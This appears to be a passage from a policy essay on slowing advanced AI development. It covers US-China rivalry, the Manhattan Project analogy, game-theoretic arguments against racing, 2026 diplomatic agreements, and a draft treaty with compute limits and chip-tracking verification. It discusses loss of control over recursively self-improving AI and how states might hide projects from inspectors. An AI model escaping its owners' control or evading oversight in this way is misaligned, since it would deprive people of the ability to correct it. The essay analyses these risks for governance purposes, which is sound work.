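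Narrow systems also have a commercial disadvantage. A company that sells a general model can offer programming, translation and medical research in one product and spread the cost of training over all its customers. Subsidizing narrow medical AI would make it cheaper, but general systems would still be profitable. Narrow systems would have to be good enough for customers to accept limits on general ones, as embryo testing was for most couples who might otherwise have wanted gene editing.

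It is also hard to say which research is safe. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, and in 2017 there was good reason to call this safety research. The method made models more likely to follow instructions, but it also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which brought far more money and competition into the field. The same uncertainty affects Anthropic's exemption for safety work, because an agent that can find out why a model fails at a task may also find out how to make the next model better at it.

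## Rivalry between states and agreements to limit it

American laws don't bind Chinese developers. The most common argument against slowing down is that if the United States holds back, China will take the lead, and an authoritarian government will then control the most powerful technology ever made. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democratic countries slowed down, and that he didn't see how anyone could convince them to stop.

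This argument holds only if China is also racing, the American lead is too short for the United States to give up any of it for safety, the winner can control what it builds, and there is no way to check whether both sides are keeping an agreement to slow down.

### China's intentions and America's lead

Many American officials assume that the United States and China are racing to build advanced AI. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a crash programme, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb, to reach human-level AI first. President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) quote both statements in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* but conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

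China is competing in AI more generally. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026) says that America's lead rests mainly on computing power and that China is determined to erase that lead. China could want better chips and products without wanting a system that builds its own successors. But ordinary improvements to coding agents could take it close to full recursive self-improvement even if its government never decided to race.

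Amodei estimates the American lead at six to twelve months. Suppose it is nine months. If American companies stopped completely, they would have nine months for safety work before Chinese companies caught up. If they went at half speed, they would stay ahead for 18 months but make nine months' worth of progress, so they would again gain nine months for safety work. Chinese developers also learn from American models and publications, so an American slowdown might slow them a little too.

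The United States therefore has time for a short delay, but not a long one. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that such a long slowdown probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei seems to expect that the United States can do most of the work alone. Even an agreement between the two countries might not last if no other country joined. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

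### The race for the atomic bomb

German chemists split the uranium atom in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter that the physicist Leo Szilard had largely drafted, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over. The fear of a German bomb was reasonable, because Germany had some of the world's best physicists and a government that would have used such a weapon.

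In 1942 German officials decided that an atomic bomb couldn't be ready in time to affect the war, and they kept the research small. That summer, the US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion and employed more than 100,000 people at its height. The German scientists never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

British intelligence officers came to doubt that Germany had a serious bomb project, but the Americans wanted proof. They got it in November 1944, when a special unit captured German scientists' papers in Strasbourg. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards because his reason for joining was gone. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested the first bomb in July and dropped two on Japan in August.

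For more than two years, the United States kept racing Germany to build an atomic bomb after Germany had dropped out. It continued even after finding out, because it was still at war with Japan, the work was nearly finished and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. The bomb gave the United States a lead of only four years. Its use on Hiroshima helped prompt Stalin to greatly expand a small Soviet programme, and his scientists, aided by spies inside the Manhattan Project, tested a bomb in August 1949.

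A defender of racing can fairly say that nobody in Washington knew in 1942 what German officials had decided, and that wrongly assuming Germany wasn't racing could have meant Hitler with an atomic bomb. Under such uncertainty, it can make sense to race even if the rival probably isn't racing. But this reasoning works best when the rival is the main danger. Before the first test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". The project went ahead because its physicists' calculations showed that the atmosphere wouldn't burn. AI developers have no comparable calculation showing that they could control a system that builds its own successors.

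### "The Manhattan Trap"

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to superintelligence are also reasons not to. People who want the United States to race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, including the ability to defeat a rival's nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments understand this and want to survive. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive from them three dangers of racing.

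The first danger is war, because a nuclear power that expects to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack its rival's data centres before the project is finished. The leading state could avoid this if its rivals didn't understand what was at stake, but then there would be no race. It could try to hide the project, but one that big is hard to hide. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody would have time for safety. If the rivals' spies can steal the model, racing gains the leader very little, and if they can't, the rivals have more reason to attack.

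The second danger is losing control of the AI. A system able to defeat every army would also threaten its owner if it stopped obeying. Slow improvement would give other countries time to catch up or interfere, so a decisive advantage is only likely if AI improves extremely fast, for example through full RSI. Methods of control are also most likely to fail when AI improves that fast.

Third, one company, project leader or security agency might control such a system. Whoever did would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign armies, so an American victory might end democracy in the United States.

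Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a "trust dilemma", or stag hunt. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. For a government that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better if *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. Even inspections that miss a great deal could provide that much confidence.

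The result depends heavily on what a government expects to gain by racing alone. If it expects a payoff of 9, instead of the 2 that Katzke and Futerman assume, holding back is the better choice only if it is more than 50% sure that its rival will hold back too. If it expects more than 10, holding back is never the better choice, however much it trusts its rival. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons for choosing a low number, but a president who thinks the danger is exaggerated won't accept it.

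They also give an example in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if it builds it. It also thinks that if it holds back, there is a 20% chance that China will build it, which it considers just as bad as losing control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build it. But an agreement that reduced the chance of a Chinese project to 5% would reverse the decision. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

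One reply is that some races are real. The Soviet Union, for example, expanded its biological weapons programme even after the United States had given up its own. Another is that a government might want AI that is merely very useful in war and trade. Such a government would have little reason to fear a pre-emptive attack, and Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general is unlikely to work. Their argument is strong against a crash programme for military supremacy but weaker against ordinary competition between companies, which is how the United States was approaching full RSI in 2026.

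Countries could also go to war over an advantage that doesn't exist. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is harder to count than missiles, so each side may judge the balance of power differently. They cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. A government unsure of this might still attack first in a crisis.

### What governments had agreed by late 2026

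Trump hosted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, in Washington in September 2026. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, but the two countries agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*). The White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term "AI". China's text used "AI" instead (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

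In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China also expected to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, on 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a similar hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Such a channel makes it less likely that an accident will be mistaken for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either side builds.

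Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi said that AI must develop under human control (Naharnet, *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit*, 2026). Xi's statement sounds more cautious, but it didn't commit China to anything.

On 21 September the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), signed by 21 leaders and ministers from 20 countries and by the president of the European Commission. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries a day later in *Dutch government publishes call from 21 countries and the EU*, and the call remained open to more. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed by then. The signatories asked companies to accept mandatory testing before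 release, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI reaches certain thresholds. They didn't ask anyone to stop or slow automated AI research.

The signatories govern hardly any of the leading AI companies, but they have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, so the Netherlands could help enforce an agreement between the United States and China.

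Civil society groups made stronger demands. In *Statement: World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, Anthony Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, urged every country to halt work on RSI immediately, license AI companies and bar those that couldn't meet basic safety requirements from its market. He also reported Trump's rejection that week of any international scheme to govern AI. The Elders, a group of former world leaders, declared that geopolitical competition is no excuse for failing to regulate and that nothing about AI's development is inevitable. Exclusion from markets could pressure a company that sells abroad, but it wouldn't stop a government from running a project in its own laboratories.

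### A treaty to stop and a plan to slow down

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting progress towards superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The draft agreement would limit how many arithmetic operations a company may use to train a model.

| Operations used in training | Proposed rule |
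|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve, and the developer may use only listed methods |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

These limits are strict enough that the treaty would ban new models the size of V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained in 2024 using about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Many larger models already exist and some are free to download, so the draft would let people keep using them but ban training them further with more than 10²³ operations.

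A second limit applies to hardware. Any connected group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴. A developer who stayed within the hardware limit would therefore need years to break the training limit.

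The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, which would act only by consensus. A technical body would keep the registers of chips and propose changes to the limits. Countries would have 120 days to gather their chips into declared sites, and would then have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. The treaty would also prohibit research into better training methods. Countries that refused to join would be unable to buy AI chips and could face sanctions. If these measures failed, members could use other means to disrupt a dangerous project, possibly including force in the worst case.

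The institute thinks its draft would work technically if governments adopted it now, but admits that the political will doesn't exist. It therefore suggests starting with easier steps, such as sharing information, and building up to the full treaty.

The AI Futures Project prefers to slow AI down without stopping it. Its scenario, *AI 2040*, describes a deal between the United States and China that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to the timetable in *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI improves quickly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, developers stop at models as capable as human geniuses and use them to study how to keep AI under control, then deploy millions of them.

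In their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, Rodriguez and Cox say that the deal bans runaway intelligence explosions but still allows extremely fast economic growth. Plan A therefore still allows AI to help build better AI, but it changes how fast that happens, who can watch and whether people can still stop it.

Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate either Plan A or the treaty. If the talks fail and China seems determined to race, he would switch to Plan B. American companies would resume work, but only as fast as necessary to stay ahead, while the United States tried to slow China down. Plan B is a sensible fallback for a country that can't get an agreement, but China could see preparations for it as proof that the United States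 never wanted one.

### Checking compliance step by step

Verification starts with counting chips, because a few factories, mostly in Taiwan, make nearly all the advanced ones. Inspectors could record each new chip's serial number and follow it to a data centre. Governments would search for older chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence and tips from employees.

Some chips would go untracked, since Plan A aims to track 98.5% of all chips. If the world had 20 million high-end chips, the missing 1.5% would be 300,000, which may be more than a leading model needs for training. This might be tolerable under Plan A, because the tracked projects would have about 65 times as much computing power as all the hidden chips and could stay well ahead of a secret project. Under the treaty, nobody would be allowed to stay ahead, so the risk would depend on how much a cheater could do with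 the hidden chips, however small their share.

The next step is to watch the data centres. A site with 100,000 chips uses well over 100 megawatts, as much as a small city, and satellites can photograph its buildings, power lines and cooling equipment. But a country could divide a project among many small sites and connect them over long distances. That makes training slower and harder to organise, though better software is reducing the disadvantage. The treaty would count chips as one group if fast links joined them or if they worked on the same job, but inspectors could apply that rule only to links they knew about.

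Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips are doing. Chips usually exchange much more data with one another during training than when answering customers' questions, so inspectors could measure or restrict this traffic. Engineers might eventually build tamper-proof monitors into the chips. Until such monitors exist, the draft relies on inspectors with physical access.

This is the weakest step for self-improving AI. An agent that designs experiments and writes training code uses chips in much the same way as an agent that helps a customer write accounting software. The draft mostly restricts training. The institute concedes that once models can do much of the work of AI research, governments will also have to control how people use them, which would be more invasive. Leading companies already had such models by late 2026.

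Finally, inspectors could interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and check permitted training runs for new methods, which would suggest that someone had done banned research. Whistleblowers would be less useful in China, where exposing a state project could lead to prison. Researchers can develop many new methods on fewer than eight chips, too few for the treaty to cover.

Each detection method can miss some cheaters as long as the others are likely to catch them. If each of four independent methods had a 40% chance of catching a hidden project, the project would escape all four only about 13% of the time. Real methods aren't independent, since putting a data centre underground could hide it from both satellites and employees' families. Even so, a government that wanted to cheat would have to evade every method for as long as the project lasted.

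Inspections can also reveal too much. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare mainly because a state that shows enough to prove its compliance may also show an enemy where it is weak. *The Manhattan Trap* suggests keeping the chips used for military AI away from those used to train the largest models, so that inspectors could examine one site without seeing the other. That would help protect military secrets, but companies would still worry about revealing their methods.

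### Cheaper training

The treaty's fixed limits would weaken as training came to need less computing power. If the computing power needed for a given model fell to a third each year, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three to stay as strict. Governments would then have to monitor individual computers, which the institute considers morally undesirable and perhaps impossible.

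Progress can also come in jumps. According to a study that the institute cites, the transformer alone, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computing power by a factor of about seven. A similar discovery could make the limit too high before inspectors had time to lower it.

This is why the institute wants to restrict research as well as chips. Plan A has a similar time limit, since its designers assume about ten years before somebody could build powerful AI on hardware nobody can track. Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* points out that the plan depends on dangerous progress still needing large data centres and scarce chips. If that stops being true in 2031, the countries will have accepted inspections and given up some secrecy for only a few years of protection. Those years could still be valuable if researchers used them well.

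### Whether the two countries would agree

Goldstein doubts that arms control for AI is achievable soon. Countries took decades to build the trust and inspection systems behind earlier treaties, and Anthropic says there isn't that much time. He also thinks China has shown interest in safeguards mainly to reduce America's lead. The September agreement weakens his case somewhat, since it shows that China will at least talk. China's motives may not matter much, because a country that is behind has a good reason to accept a slowdown whether or not it fears AI.

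Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that verification can't settle who keeps the lead. Plan A would let Chinese companies catch up and share in American methods, which makes it harder to sell in Washington, where many politicians want to prevent that. If the deal preserved a large American advantage instead, China would see it as containment. This objection is stronger than the claim that nobody could check an agreement, because inspectors can verify that each side is complying but can't make the terms attractive to both.

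The leaders of two rival countries can still accept a deal that requires one of them to give up its lead if they come to believe the alternative is dangerous enough. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, also for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, a belief that somebody will eventually invent whatever is possible. He thinks this makes an indefinite pause look impractical but leaves room for slowing down. Plan A doesn't require anyone to reject that fatalism, because its designers expect superintelligence to arrive eventually.

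An agreement could also give a few people too much power. Under the draft treaty, American and Chinese inspectors could each veto a medium-sized training run anywhere in the coalition. Either government could use this to block a competitor's product, and together they could exempt themselves from rules that everyone else had to follow. The institute replies that the present course is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence.

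That comparison is persuasive if someone would otherwise build a controllable superintelligence soon. If not, the treaty would give governments new surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that might never happen. The rules on chips could stay fairly narrow, because hardly anyone owns more than 16 H100s. The ban on research would be more dangerous to civil liberties, because governments would have to monitor what thousands of scientists worked on and published, possibly for decades.
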